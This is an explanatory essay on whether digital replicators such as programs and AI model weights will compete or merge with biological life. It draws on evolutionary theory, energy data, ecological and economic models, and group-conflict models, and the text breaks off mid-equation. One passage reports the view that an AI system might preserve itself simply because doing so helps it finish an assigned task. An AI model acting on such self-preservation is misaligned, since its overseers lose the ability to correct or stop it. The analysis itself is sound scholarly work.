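# Competition and Cooperation Between Digital Replicators and Biological Life

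## Replicators, major transitions and the question about digital life

Digital replicators are pieces of digital code whose features affect how many copies people or machines make of them. Examples include programs, files and the trained numerical weights of an AI model. Living things also multiply by copying information, in the form of DNA, so some biologists have asked how the two kinds of replicator will affect each other. Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016), in *Information in the Biosphere*, named two possible outcomes. Biological and digital code could compete through natural selection, or they could fuse into a higher-level "superorganism" whose biological and digital parts divide the work of handling information with little conflict.

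In their article, biologists Michael Gillings and Darrell Kemp and communication researcher Martin Hilbert argue largely by analogy. They place digital technology in a series with the origins of DNA, multicellular organisms and human language, and conclude that another change of the same order is already under way. How far the analogy holds depends on the definitions of "replicator", "natural selection" and "transition". Evolutionary biologists have defined the first two fairly exactly but still disagree about the third.

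### Replicators and natural selection

Richard Dawkins, who brought the word replicator into evolutionary biology, defined it in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", which would include a photocopied page. The replicators that matter for evolution are those Dawkins called active, whose own nature affects how often they are copied. A gene is the standard biological example. A post on a social network is a digital one, since some posts spread because of what they contain, while Gillings and colleagues observed that many posts on Twitter are never copied.

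*Against Replicator Terminology* objects to the term "replicator" because it suggests high-fidelity copying, and recommends "gene" for any small chunk of heritable information. There is a precedent for using "gene" this broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* quotes George Williams's 1966 definition of a gene as hereditary information for which the selection bias is several or many times the rate at which the information changes on its own. This definition doesn't mention DNA, so a computer file that copies almost without error would satisfy it if anything favoured the file over its rivals.

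Most biologists start from three conditions for natural selection, which Lewontin (1970) stated in *The Units of Selection*: individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and parents and offspring resemble each other in that success. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, called Lewontin's version perhaps the most commonly cited summary and offered two reformulations. A collection of things that meets all three conditions is a Darwinian population.

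The conditions do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so Lewontin could apply them to cultural inheritance as well as to genes. They also do not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Digital replicators could therefore evolve by natural selection without taking anything from living things, so evidence that they evolve is not enough to show that they compete with us.

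An experiment that Lewontin described shows how little a Darwinian population needs. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the chemical building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, and added RNA as a template. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, and under some conditions the mutant molecules multiplied faster than the original. When the mixture contained a substance that hinders RNA synthesis, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. The RNA did not copy itself, since the experimenters supplied the enzyme and the raw material. A program similarly needs a computer and electricity. Gillings and colleagues answered the objection that digital systems depend on outside support by comparing one without power to an animal deprived of energy. The RNA is a better comparison, because an animal carries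 its own machinery for reproduction.

Computer viruses are plausibly a digital population of this kind. The viruses vary, the ones that antivirus software misses leave more copies, and each copy has the features of its parent. People may have written the variants, but Lewontin's conditions don't require variation to come from a particular source.

An evolutionary individual is a unit that reproduces as a whole and that selection acts on as a whole. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, gives the honeybee colony as an example. Colonies differ from one another, they produce daughter colonies, and the daughters resemble the parent because they descend from a single queen. A colony also contains smaller individuals, including the bees, their cells, and the mitochondria inside those cells, which descend from free-living bacteria. Selection at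 a lower level can damage the level above, as when a mutation makes a cell divide uncontrollably and form a tumour. A computer virus whose routines all travel in one file is a simple digital counterpart of an evolutionary individual. The routines are copied together or not at all, so none can multiply at the expense of the rest.

### Five comparisons between digital and biological information

Gillings and colleagues based their case on five comparisons, of storage, replication, expression, selection and variation.

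The storage comparison measures both genomes and hard disks in bytes. DNA has four letters, so one byte can record four nucleotide pairs. By this measure, digital information was growing fast enough in 2016 to overtake the DNA of the whole biosphere in about 110 years. But the comparison is of capacity, so a byte of duplicated video counts as much as a byte of a working gene.

Digital replicators have a clear advantage in copying accuracy. The article gives indicative error rates of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ for RNA, 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁰ for DNA and about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁷ for digital code. The digital range is so wide because engineers can choose the error rate within it. Claude Shannon's noisy-channel coding theorem shows that a sender who stays within a channel's capacity can make the error rate as small as desired. Language copying also became more accurate as it moved from speech to manuscripts to print, which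 Gillings and colleagues compare to the step from RNA to DNA.

Expression is the step from stored information to effects in the world. Genes affect the world through bodies, which philosophers of biology call interactors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains an interactor as an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole and thereby makes some replicators multiply more than others. Digital code has its effects through running software. The examples from 2016 include algorithms that choose what web users see, set prices, organise workers and deliver cognitive behavioural therapy. In an AI system, the file of model weights would be the replicator and the running system would be the interactor.

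The comparison of selection bears most directly on competition. Gillings and colleagues wrote that digital replicators do not compete for resources in quite the way organisms do: "They simply compete for reproduction." Each download copies a video using almost no resources, and the video may reach billions of machines within hours and be forgotten days later. They acknowledged in the same passage that all of this depends on a supply of electricity, so the contrast with organisms is one of degree.

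Copying errors are very rare in digital code, although the speed of copying may make up for this over a given period. Recombination is a more important source of variation. An animal can draw new combinations only from its parents' genes, whereas in principle any piece of digital information can combine with any other. An early example is software that composes in the style of Mozart.

The analogy is weakest in how change arises. The authors concede that digital change is "more Lamarckian than neo-Darwinian". Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, a naturalist before Darwin, held that organisms pass on to their offspring the improvements they acquire during life. In the neo-Darwinian account, mutations arise without regard to what would be useful, and selection acts on them afterwards. Digital code changes mostly because somebody changes it for a purpose. Wikipedia had undergone more than 750 million edits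 when the article appeared, most of them directed rather than random, and every later copy of a page inherits the edits made to it.

Lewontin's conditions do not specify where variation comes from, so digital code can still meet them when an editor supplies the variation. The outcome is harder to predict, however. When variation is blind, the features that spread are those that produce more copies. An editor's aims also shape the features, and the editor may want something that does not increase the number of copies, or even reduces it.

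### Two meanings of "major transition"

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry introduced the idea of a major transition in a book and an article in 1995. In *The major evolutionary transitions*, Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1995) wrote that evolution has no general tendency towards complexity, yet plants and animals are more complex than single cells. They explained this by a short series of transitions that changed how life stores and transmits information.

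The book also gave a second description, which Okasha (2022) quotes in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. In many of the transitions, entities that could once replicate independently "can replicate only as part of a larger whole" afterwards. Here the unit that reproduces changes. The complex cell, which arose when one simple microbe came to live inside another, fits both descriptions. The replacement of RNA by DNA as the store of genetic information fits only the first, as does human language in Okasha's view.

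Biologists disagree about whether major transitions should include both changes in individuality and changes in information. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, calls this double account "a feature rather than a bug", and his revised list has a column for each. Okasha reads him as arguing that a change in information often has to come before a change in individuality can be complete. For instance, cells in a body could not specialise until they could pass on their specialised state when they divided. Okasha himself would drop the information criterion. He finds the notion of a "way" of transmitting information unclear, and he doubts that anyone can build a general theory on such a mixed list. Herron (2020), in *What are the major transitions?*, also wants to count only events that produce a new population of evolutionary individuals, which would exclude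 the genetic code and language. This narrower kind of event is usually called a transition in individuality.

The dispute matters here because digital technology does well on the first criterion and poorly on the second. Less than one per cent of humanity's stored information was digital in the mid-1980s, and Gillings and colleagues put the share above 99 per cent thirty years later. By almost any standard, this changed how information is stored and transmitted. But people can still have children without computers, and programs can spread without human births. Printing had already changed the storage of information in much the same sense, without making readers part of a larger reproducing unit.

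Gillings and colleagues bridge the gap with a remark by the biologist David Queller that major changes in the transmission of information "very often" arise when smaller units coalesce into larger ones, which leaves room for exceptions. If Szathmáry is right, a union of people and machines may need digital storage, among other things, but that is not a reason to expect the union.

### Partners and how they pass between generations

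Queller also divided transitions in individuality by who takes part. Fraternal transitions unite relatives, as when the daughters of one cell stay together and become a body. The first benefit is usually size, and specialisation follows. Egalitarian transitions unite partners that are unlike from the start, each contributing something the other lacks, and the usual example is the complex cell. A union of humans and digital systems would have to be egalitarian, and Rainey points out that heredity is particularly difficult for such unions. Each partner can multiply by itself, so something has to ensure that the same combination recurs in the next generation.

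Most partnerships between unlike organisms never go that far, and biologists classify them by which partners benefit. In parasitism, one partner multiplies in a way that harms the other. The simplest parasites may be as old as replication. Models of early life include molecules that are copied with the help of their neighbours but, as Szathmáry puts it, return no aid. A computer virus is likewise a parasite of the programs whose machine it uses. In mutualism, both partners do better together than apart. Bees and flowering plants are one example, and a navigation program that saves its users time while gaining new users may be another.

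Domestication is a different kind of category because it describes control. One partner manages the other's reproduction and picks the variants it prefers, as farmers have done with wheat and as a software company does when it chooses which version to distribute. Wheat has become far more numerous in the process, so domestication can be mutualism if benefit is measured by the number of copies.

How a partner reaches its next host also matters. In vertical transmission, it passes from parent to offspring, as *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids, does. In horizontal transmission, it moves between unrelated hosts, as influenza does. Digital code can spread either way. A parent may give a child an old phone with the applications still on it, a case that Rainey discusses, but far more copies spread between strangers by download. A vertically transmitted partner multiplies only if its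 host does, so it benefits when the host reproduces. Code that spreads by download doesn't get this benefit, because it can multiply without its host having offspring.

### Four possible outcomes

Instead of a choice between competition and fusion, these distinctions give four possible outcomes: displacement, exploitation, lasting mutualism and merger. Different digital replicators may end up in different relationships with us at the same time.

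Displacement means that digital systems spread and living populations shrink as a result, with no joint unit forming. Grey squirrels have replaced red squirrels this way in parts of the United Kingdom, and Rainey uses the case to illustrate a largely ecological process, in contrast to selection among units that reproduce as wholes. The idea that biological and digital code might compete "via natural selection" is therefore somewhat loose, because selection usually sorts the variants within a population, and people and programs do not belong to one population. If programs crowd us out, they will do it as one species crowds out another, by taking something we need. To establish displacement, an observer would have to find living populations in decline and trace the decline to digital systems taking energy, land or other necessities. Growth in digital information alone would not be enough. According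 to the review *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions*, simpler forms of life typically continue alongside more complex ones even after a major transition.

In exploitation, both sides persist, but one multiplies at the other's expense. The evidence would be that one side survives and reproduces better with the association than without it, while the other does worse. Either side could be the exploiter. Software might spread through features that harm its users, or people might keep digital systems in a state that suits people but limits the number of copies. Gillings and colleagues accept that every symbiosis leaves room for cheating. They add that an AI system could become a threat without being self-aware, since it might preserve itself simply because doing so helps it finish an assigned task.

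The same comparison would show lasting mutualism if both sides gained, each could still reproduce without the other or change partners, and the arrangement held over many generations. Legumes and the soil bacteria that supply them with nitrogen have this kind of relationship. Okasha warns against regarding such a partnership as the early stage of a merger. Cooperation at an intermediate level may be stable, and full transitions may be rare and need specific conditions; most lineages of simple microbes have never gone through one.

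Merger into one evolutionary individual has the strictest criteria. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, require that the parts can replicate only within the larger unit and that conflict inside the unit is negligible. Aphids and *Buchnera* meet both criteria, but legumes and their bacteria meet neither, and neither do humans as members of a society. This last result counts against the view of Gillings and colleagues that human society is already a superorganism and digital technology is its next stage. However, Szathmáry keeps societies with language on his list of transitions, and Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, describe the question as controversial.

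For humans and digital systems, merger would mean that people could not raise children without a digital partner, that the partner multiplied only when they did, and that the resulting pairs differed from one another and passed on their differences together. As evidence that a transition is already in progress, Gillings and colleagues cite cochlear implants, automated share trading, autopilots, and the one in three American marriages that began online. These examples show reliance on machines rather than merger, though the last is related to human reproduction. Couples who met online can have children without passing on the dating software, and the software goes on to its next user whether or not they have children.

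## Whether digital systems and living things compete for the same resources

To reach their forecast of 110 years, Gillings and colleagues estimated that the world's digital storage held about 5 × 10²¹ bytes in 2014 and that the DNA in all the cells on Earth held about 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes, more than two million billion times as much. They estimated that digital storage was growing by 30 to 38 per cent a year.

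The number of years is ln(2.65 × 10¹⁵) / ln(1 + g), where 2.65 × 10¹⁵ is the ratio of the two totals and g is the yearly growth rate. Growth of 38 per cent gives 110 years and growth of 30 per cent gives 135, so the article's figure is at the early end of the range. If growth slowed to 10 per cent a year, the wait would be about 370 years. The starting amount matters much less. In Business Insider Australia's *Digital progress is starting to look like evolution in nature*, the same researchers put the capacity of the internet near 10²⁴ bytes. That is 200 times the storage figure in the journal article, but it brings the date forward by only 16 to 20 years at growth rates of 38 to 30 per cent.

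The amount of digital information may well not keep growing at its recent rate for a century. A memory card that holds a terabyte (10¹² bytes) weighs about a quarter of a gram. Enough such cards to hold as much information as the world's DNA would weigh about 3 × 10²¹ kilograms, roughly a twentieth of the mass of the Moon, while the DNA itself weighs about 6 × 10¹³ kilograms. Unless storage becomes far denser, growth will stop long before the amount of digital information matches the amount in DNA.

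Even if digital storage did match the biosphere's DNA, we would learn little about evolution, because most DNA consists of repeated copies. Trillions of cells in a human body hold much the same genome, and the estimate for the biosphere counts every one of them. Gillings and colleagues also counted each living person's genome only once and got about 10¹⁹ bytes. Digital storage was already 500 times larger than that in 2014, but it is billions of times smaller than human DNA if we count every cell.

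Neither count measures fitness, which depends on how many copies a replicator leaves compared with its rivals. The largest plant genome in the article has about 40 times as many base pairs as a human genome, but this does not make the plant a better competitor. Competition also requires a resource that both sides use, and a byte on a disk takes no room from a cell.

Lingam, Frank and Balbi (2023), in *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere*, compared the flow of information instead of the stock. (The technosphere is the whole of the machines and networks that people have built.) For the biosphere they counted only prokaryotes, the simple microbes without a cell nucleus, which outnumber complex cells by about a thousand to one. They multiplied four numbers:

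- 7 × 10²⁹ microbes living in biofilms, the layers that microbes form on surfaces
- six neighbours for each microbe
- 0.4 per cent of the microbes signalling at any moment
- 10⁻⁴ bits per second passing between each pair.

Microbes process information at a combined rate of about 1.7 × 10²⁴ bits per second. Internet traffic, used as the measure for the technosphere, ran at 3.8 × 10¹⁴ bits per second in 2017. In 2022 the biosphere's rate was still roughly a billion times higher. If traffic keeps growing at 26 per cent a year, it will reach the microbes' rate around 2113.

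Lingam and colleagues call this a heuristic estimate, and two of the four numbers are poorly known. For example, experiments with the gut bacterium *E. coli* have given signalling rates from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² bits per second, and the higher rate would delay the crossing by about 20 years. Lingam and colleagues also remark that their date is close to the one for storage, but the agreement is partly coincidental because the two calculations use different growth rates. At 26 per cent annual growth, the storage totals would take about 154 years to meet.

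Information flow is a weak sign of competition for the same reason that storage is. The same paper estimates that all human conversation carries about 3.2 × 10¹¹ bits per second, less than a thousandth of internet traffic in 2017, but this difference doesn't show that the internet is displacing speech. The paper also cites an estimate that cells use about a million times less energy to compute than electronic devices do, so bit counts are a poor guide to resource use.

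### Electricity, land, water and materials

Living things and digital systems both need energy, although in different forms. In theory, a computer must use energy only when it erases information, a result physicists call Landauer's principle. Gillings and colleagues note that real computers use far more energy than this principle requires. They run on electricity, which plants and animals cannot use as food. Digital systems and living things therefore compete indirectly, over the fuel and other inputs used to generate electricity and over what the electricity is used for. Gas burned to power a data centre cannot also be used to make fertiliser, and people need electricity to pump water and refrigerate food.

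AI systems run mainly in data centres, the buildings that house servers. *Energy demand from AI*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of world consumption. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates 485 TWh for 2025. The world used 28,200 TWh that year, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, so data centres' share had risen to 1.7 per cent.

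The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the agency's later *World Energy Outlook 2026* puts the figure at 1,000 TWh. The agency expects the world to use 33,600 TWh by then, so data centres would take about 3 per cent on either projection. AI's share would be smaller, since data centres also handle email, banking and video, though AI-optimised sites account for about three quarters of the expected increase.

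Data centres use a smaller share of the world's electricity than some earlier writers supposed. Gillings and colleagues reported in 2016 that the share was already almost 3 per cent, a level that the IEA does not expect until 2030. Read as a trend, the two figures would imply that the share fell over a decade in which digital technology spread enormously, though the sources may define data centres differently.

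Data centres' electricity demand rose by 17 per cent in 2025, while total demand rose by 3 per cent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Electricity use excluding data centres is still projected to rise, from about 27,700 TWh in 2025 to about 32,600 TWh in 2030, an increase of 18 per cent. For data centres to displace other users, the electricity left for those users would have to shrink, or at least fall short of what people need.

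Projections of data centres' electricity demand beyond 2030 vary widely. In 2025, before the latest surge in investment, the IEA published three alternative cases for 2035 alongside its main one. If firms adopt AI faster and build data centres with fewer delays, demand passes 1,700 TWh, or about 4.4 per cent of the world total. With better efficiency, it is about 970 TWh. With slow adoption and local bottlenecks, it levels off near 700 TWh, under 2 per cent of the total.

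Efficiency alone does not determine whether digital systems compete with living things for energy, because total use can rise even when each copy or use needs little. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But people have also taken up video generation and AI agents, which can need hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query.

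Competition is sharper in some places. Asianet Newsable reports that planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can supply, although the IEA expects developers to build only some of them. Data centres in the United States used about 540 kilowatt-hours per inhabitant in 2024, compared with less than one in Africa. The extra demand can raise household electricity prices where supply is tight, but the IEA finds that it can lower them where there is spare capacity, because more customers share the fixed cost of the grid.

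Land and water are also local, and for wild species they matter more than electricity. Many data centres evaporate water for cooling, which has a much larger effect in a dry valley than in a wet one. The buildings are compact for the power they use. By 2027 a single rack of AI servers the size of a refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Much of the land a data centre needs, and most of its effect on habitats, may therefore be elsewhere, at solar farms, gas fields and mines.

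Digital systems compete with one another for some of the scarcest materials without taking anything from living things. One example is high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, which the IEA expects to remain in short supply until at least the end of 2027. But digital systems also compete with people for gas turbines, which homes and hospitals depend on. Turbine orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025, and manufacturers are struggling to keep up.

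### When competition ends in exclusion

Sharing a resource does not mean that one side must disappear. Ecologists analyse the possible outcomes with a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed separately in the 1920s:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and dN₁/dt and dN₂/dt are their rates of change. Each r is the rate at which that population grows when it has plenty of room. Each K is that population's carrying capacity, the number the environment can support when the other species is absent. The competition coefficient α₁₂ measures the effect of one member of species 2 on species 1, counted in members of species 1. If α₁₂ is 0.5, two members of species 2 use up as much of what species 1 needs as one member of species 1 does. The coefficient α₂₁ measures the effect of species 1 on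 species 2 in the same way.

To find who wins, suppose that species 2 has filled its environment and a few members of species 1 arrive. N₂ is then K₂ and N₁ is close to zero, so species 1 grows only if α₁₂K₂ is less than K₁. If α₁₂K₂ is greater than K₁, the established species leaves no room and the newcomers die out. By the same reasoning species 2 can invade a full population of species 1 only if α₂₁K₁ is less than K₂. Species 2 excludes species 1 whatever the starting numbers when

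α₁₂K₂ > K₁ and α₂₁K₁ < K₂.

For example, suppose both carrying capacities are 100, with α₁₂ = 1.2 and α₂₁ = 0.8. At its carrying capacity, species 2 limits species 1 as much as 120 members of species 1 would, which is more than the 100 the environment can support. Species 1 at its carrying capacity limits species 2 only as much as 80 members of species 2 would, so species 2 can still grow, and species 1 disappears. If both coefficients were 0.8, each species could invade the other and the two would coexist. If both were 1.2, neither could invade, and the species with the head start would usually win.

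The growth rates r₁ and r₂ do not appear in these conditions. A population that multiplies a thousand times faster reaches its limit sooner, but speed alone does not let it exclude a slower one. This weakens the argument from the rapid copying of digital information. The outcome depends on how many digital systems the world can support and how much each takes from living things.

However, the equations are difficult to apply to digital systems because they treat K₂ as a fixed feature of the environment, as it might be for a second species of squirrel. For digital systems, K₂ depends on people, who build the servers, supply them with power and pay for their services. More people, or richer ones, can support more digital systems, and without people the machines would stop. A model of the relationship has to include this dependence.

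### A toy model of dependence

The following equations are an illustration. The numbers are invented, and the model is far too simple to forecast anything.

dH/dt = rH(1 − (H + aD)/K)

dD/dt = sD(1 − D/(m + kH))

H is the human population and D is the amount of digital systems in operation, both in arbitrary units. K is the number of people the environment can support without digital systems. The coefficient a is how much each unit of digital systems reduces the room for people, and it is negative if digital systems create more room than they take. The growth rates are r and s. The carrying capacity of digital systems is kH + m, where k is the amount of digital systems that each unit of people supports and m is the digital capacity that needs no humans, such as capacity from power stations and chip factories that machines could run and repair themselves.

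Both populations stop changing when D = m + kH and H + aD = K. Putting the first equation into the second gives

H = (K − am)/(1 + ak).

If the result is negative, humans settle at zero. With K = 100 and k = 1, the model gives these outcomes:

| Effect on people (a) | Independent capacity (m) | Humans settle at | Digital systems settle at | Outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 67 | 67 | Exploitation |
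| 0.5 | 100 | 33 | 133 | Humans persist in smaller numbers |
| 0.5 | 200 | 0 | 200 | Exclusion |
| −0.2 | 0 | 125 | 125 | Mutualism |
| −0.2 | 200 | 175 | 375 | Humans gain from independent systems |

Without digital systems, the human population would settle at 100 units. In the top row it is a third smaller, but it cannot fall to zero, because digital systems decline whenever the human population does. Even if each unit of digital systems did twenty times as much harm (a = 10), about 9 units of humans would remain. A parasite that cannot live without its host is similarly limited in how far it can reduce the host's numbers. These equations ignore chance, however, and a small population can still die out by chance.

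The harm per unit is the same in the next two rows, and only m changes. Each additional unit of independent capacity reduces the human population by a third of a unit. When a times m reaches K, the machines that need no humans use up everything that humans need, and exploitation becomes exclusion. The equations don't represent hostility or any other aim. Digital systems in the third row take no more per unit than those in the first, but they no longer decline when people do.

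Independence does no harm by itself. In the last row, the digital systems can run without people, but people are better off than in any other row because a is negative. Exclusion requires both a positive a and a large m. The model breaks down if the benefits are too strong. With a = −1 and k = 1, each side's growth keeps making room for the other, so both grow without limit. A realistic version would need a ceiling on the total.

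At present m is probably close to zero. The bottlenecks the IEA lists are evidence of this, since data centres depend on chip makers, turbine manufacturers, grid operators and investors, all of which rely on human work. If m were larger, we would see mines, factories and power stations operate and repair themselves for long periods without staff. Automation that still depends on a few indispensable people would raise output without raising m very much.

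The sign of a is less clear, even for energy alone. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035 if the barriers to using them fell. That is about 3,600 TWh, or roughly twice what data centres would use in the highest of the 2035 cases. But the IEA finds that energy companies are not yet making full use of AI. It also calculates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent, which might cancel the saving of about 3 per cent. Besides energy, K depends on food, medicine and peace.

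The model treats humans as a single population that cannot make choices. In reality, people decide how many data centres to build, and they can refuse to build factories that run without people. Some people may also gain from a larger m while others lose, so a group could raise m even if this left humanity as a whole worse off. How resources are then divided depends largely on who can pay for them.

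### Comparative advantage and subsistence

In *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, economist Anton Korinek (2018) asked what determines how resources are allocated between humans and AI agents, and whether a functioning economy even needs humans. He treats the two symmetrically, since both take in scarce resources to maintain themselves and both contribute to production. As he puts it in the Darden School of Business article *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity". In the same article, he describes their present relationship as a symbiosis in which the two are "co-evolving together".

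David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage seems to offer people some protection. He showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade, even when one is better at producing everything, if each specialises in whatever it gives up least to produce. On this view, people could keep trading with AI systems that outperform them at every task.

Suppose that in one day a person can grow four meals or process two files, while an AI system with a robot can grow 400 meals or process 4,000 files. To process one file, the person gives up two meals, and the owner of the AI system gives up a tenth of a meal. If they trade at one meal per file, the person gets a file for one meal instead of two, and the owner gets a meal for one file instead of ten. Both gain, even though the AI system is a hundred times better at farming.

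Korinek accepts the theory but disputes what people infer from it. In AEI's *5 Quick Questions for Economist Anton Korinek*, he says that an exchange may benefit both sides without providing a living. People could still find work when AI can do every job, but the pay might not keep them alive.

The farming example leaves out this possibility because the person in it already has a plot of land. Suppose instead that a landlord owns the plot and can let it to a data centre for the price of ten meals a day. A tenant who grows four meals a day could not match that rent. Trading meals for files would still benefit both sides, but the person would have nowhere to grow the meals. A person who owned the plot would be better off, because they could let it to the data centre and buy ten meals a day instead of growing four.

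Ricardo's argument also takes the number of workers on each side as given. A rich country cannot copy its workforce, so its workers leave some jobs to people elsewhere, but firms can keep adding AI systems as long as the extra output covers the cost. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) presents a model in which AI can replace one kind of labour, and firms pay either the wage or the price of AI for that work, whichever is lower. While AI is more expensive, it does not affect the wage. During the transition the two prices are equal, so a further fall in the price of AI also lowers the wage.

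A hypothetical case shows how this could leave workers without enough to eat. An adult needs about 2.8 kilowatt-hours of food energy a day. If an AI system could do a day's work for the price of one kilowatt-hour of electricity, equipment included, an employer would pay a person no more than that for the same work. Food normally costs far more per unit of energy than electricity, because growing it takes land, water and work, so the wage would not buy enough food. The employer and the worker might still both prefer this arrangement to no deal, as the theory predicts.

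In the 2026 model, however, people still have work. Once AI has taken over the tasks of the replaceable workers, those workers move into producing AI, and their wage depends on what they add there. Other workers complement AI and help both to build it and to make final goods. AI production still uses human labour, which corresponds roughly to m = 0 in the toy model. Workers would lose this protection if AI systems could also build AI systems more cheaply than people can.

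Wages today are a weak guide to wages later. In a talk summarized in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek argues that wages will probably rise until automation passes a certain point and then collapse suddenly. In his account, land was scarce and people were plentiful for most of history. The Industrial Revolution made labour the scarce factor, and AI could reverse that by making labour something that firms can manufacture. He put the idea more bluntly in the title of an earlier talk, *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018), a reference to Thomas Malthus, who argued that population tends to grow until it presses against the supply of food.

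People could be unable to afford necessities even if most goods were abundant. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek considers the possibility that computers, robots and human labour become relatively cheaper while housing, energy and food become more expensive. A worker might then be able to afford almost unlimited software but not rent. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) describes a more extreme case, in which wages fall to the minimum that people need to survive and work, or to zero if human labour is no longer competitive.

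It is uncertain how scarce land and energy would become. Korinek notes that expensive land has encouraged people to build skyscrapers, and that it might eventually lead machines to settle beyond the Earth. Matter or energy could then be the final limit. Such adjustments take time, though, and people need food in the meantime. The projected growth in electricity for other users up to 2030 suggests that a general shortage has not begun, but the projection does not apply to an economy in which most human labour is replaceable.

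Wages are also not the only source of income. People who own land, power stations or shares in AI companies would gain from the same price changes that hurt those who have only their labour, and governments could tax the gains and share them out. A population could live well with a market wage of zero if it kept a secure claim on part of what the machines produced. The danger is greatest for people who have neither property nor political influence, and they could lose access to resources long before the total human population fell.

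Markets may also fail to direct machines towards human needs. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a survey chapter for economists on how AI agents might change markets and what institutions they would require, describes a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes. The model combines the standard theory of competitive markets with evolutionary game theory. Each machine can make either consumer goods for people or copies of itself, and some "mutant machines" tend to multiply faster than one for one. If buyers cannot perfectly distinguish these from machines that work properly, the price system no longer allocates productive resources well, even if nobody wants more machines for their own sake.

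## How conflict is suppressed when separate reproducers merge

The mutant machines in Ely and Szentes's model multiply at the expense of the economy that supplies them. Any group of reproducers has the same weakness. Each member benefits from what the group produces but can gain more by taking more than its share, and if most members do this, the group produces little. Two partners may therefore fail to merge even when both would do better merged. In *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups* (1995), evolutionary biologist Steven Frank raised this problem for the earliest replicators. Molecules that used a group's products without contributing should have outcompeted those that contributed, so it is not obvious why they didn't prevent the first cells from forming.

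### Frank's model of a group

Frank's simplest model gives each member of a group a level of grabbing, z, between 0 and 1. Z is the average level in the group. The member's fitness is

w = (z/Z)(1 − Z).

The fraction z/Z is the member's share of the group's resources, and 1 − Z is the amount available to share. If everyone grabs at 0.5, each member has a fitness of 0.5. In a large group, a member that grabs at 0.6 gets 1.2 times the average share and a fitness of about 0.6, because its grabbing barely changes Z. Other members can gain in the same way, but everyone's fitness falls as grabbing spreads.

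The stable level, z∗, is the one at which a member that grabs slightly more or slightly less does no better. Frank (2011), in *Demography and the tragedy of the commons*, finds it by adding two effects of a small increase in z. The increase raises the member's share, which adds to its fitness at the rate (1 − Z)/Z. But if the group consists of relatives, a member that grabs more tends to have neighbours that also grab more. The group's average is then higher by r times the member's own increase, where r is relatedness, and this lowers fitness at the rate rz/Z². At the stable level z and Z both equal z∗, and the two effects cancel:

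(1 − z∗)/z∗ − r/z∗ = 0, so z∗ = 1 − r.

| Relatedness (r) | Stable level of grabbing (z∗) | What the group produces (1 − z∗) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A clone leaves its common resource intact. When r is zero, members grab as much as they can and the group produces nothing.

Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, counts a member as part of its own group, so relatedness (r) is 1/n in a group of n unrelated members. It is 0.25 in a group of four and approaches zero only in large groups. Frank (2009), in *Evolutionary Foundations of Cooperation and Group Cohesion*, treats r as any correlation in behaviour among the members. This correlation can come from shared ancestry, but it can also arise because similar individuals choose each other or because an outside force makes them behave alike.

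A long future together makes cooperation more likely, but only if r is above zero. In the 2011 paper, Frank extends the model to a colony that grows over several generations and survives better if it is large. The ratio of cooperation to grabbing changes from r : (1 − r) to r(1 + γ) : (1 − r), where γ increases with the amount of growth the colony has ahead of it and with how much its survival depends on its size. With r = 0.25 and γ = 3, the stable level of cooperation rises from 25 to 57 per cent. With r = 0, it stays at zero for any γ.

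People and programs have no common ancestor from which to inherit a tendency to cooperate, so the relatedness between them is zero and kinship cannot hold a human-digital union together. *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies* lists policing, punishment, sanctions and random allocation of reproduction as the usual substitutes when relatedness is low. Partners can also be selective about whom they join, and how a symbiont reaches its next host can change what benefits the symbiont.

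### Policing

Policing means that members spend some of their own resources on stopping one another from grabbing. Let a be the amount that one member spends, A the average in its group, and c the cost per unit. Frank's equation becomes

w = (1 − ca)[A + (1 − A)z/Z][1 − (1 − A)Z].

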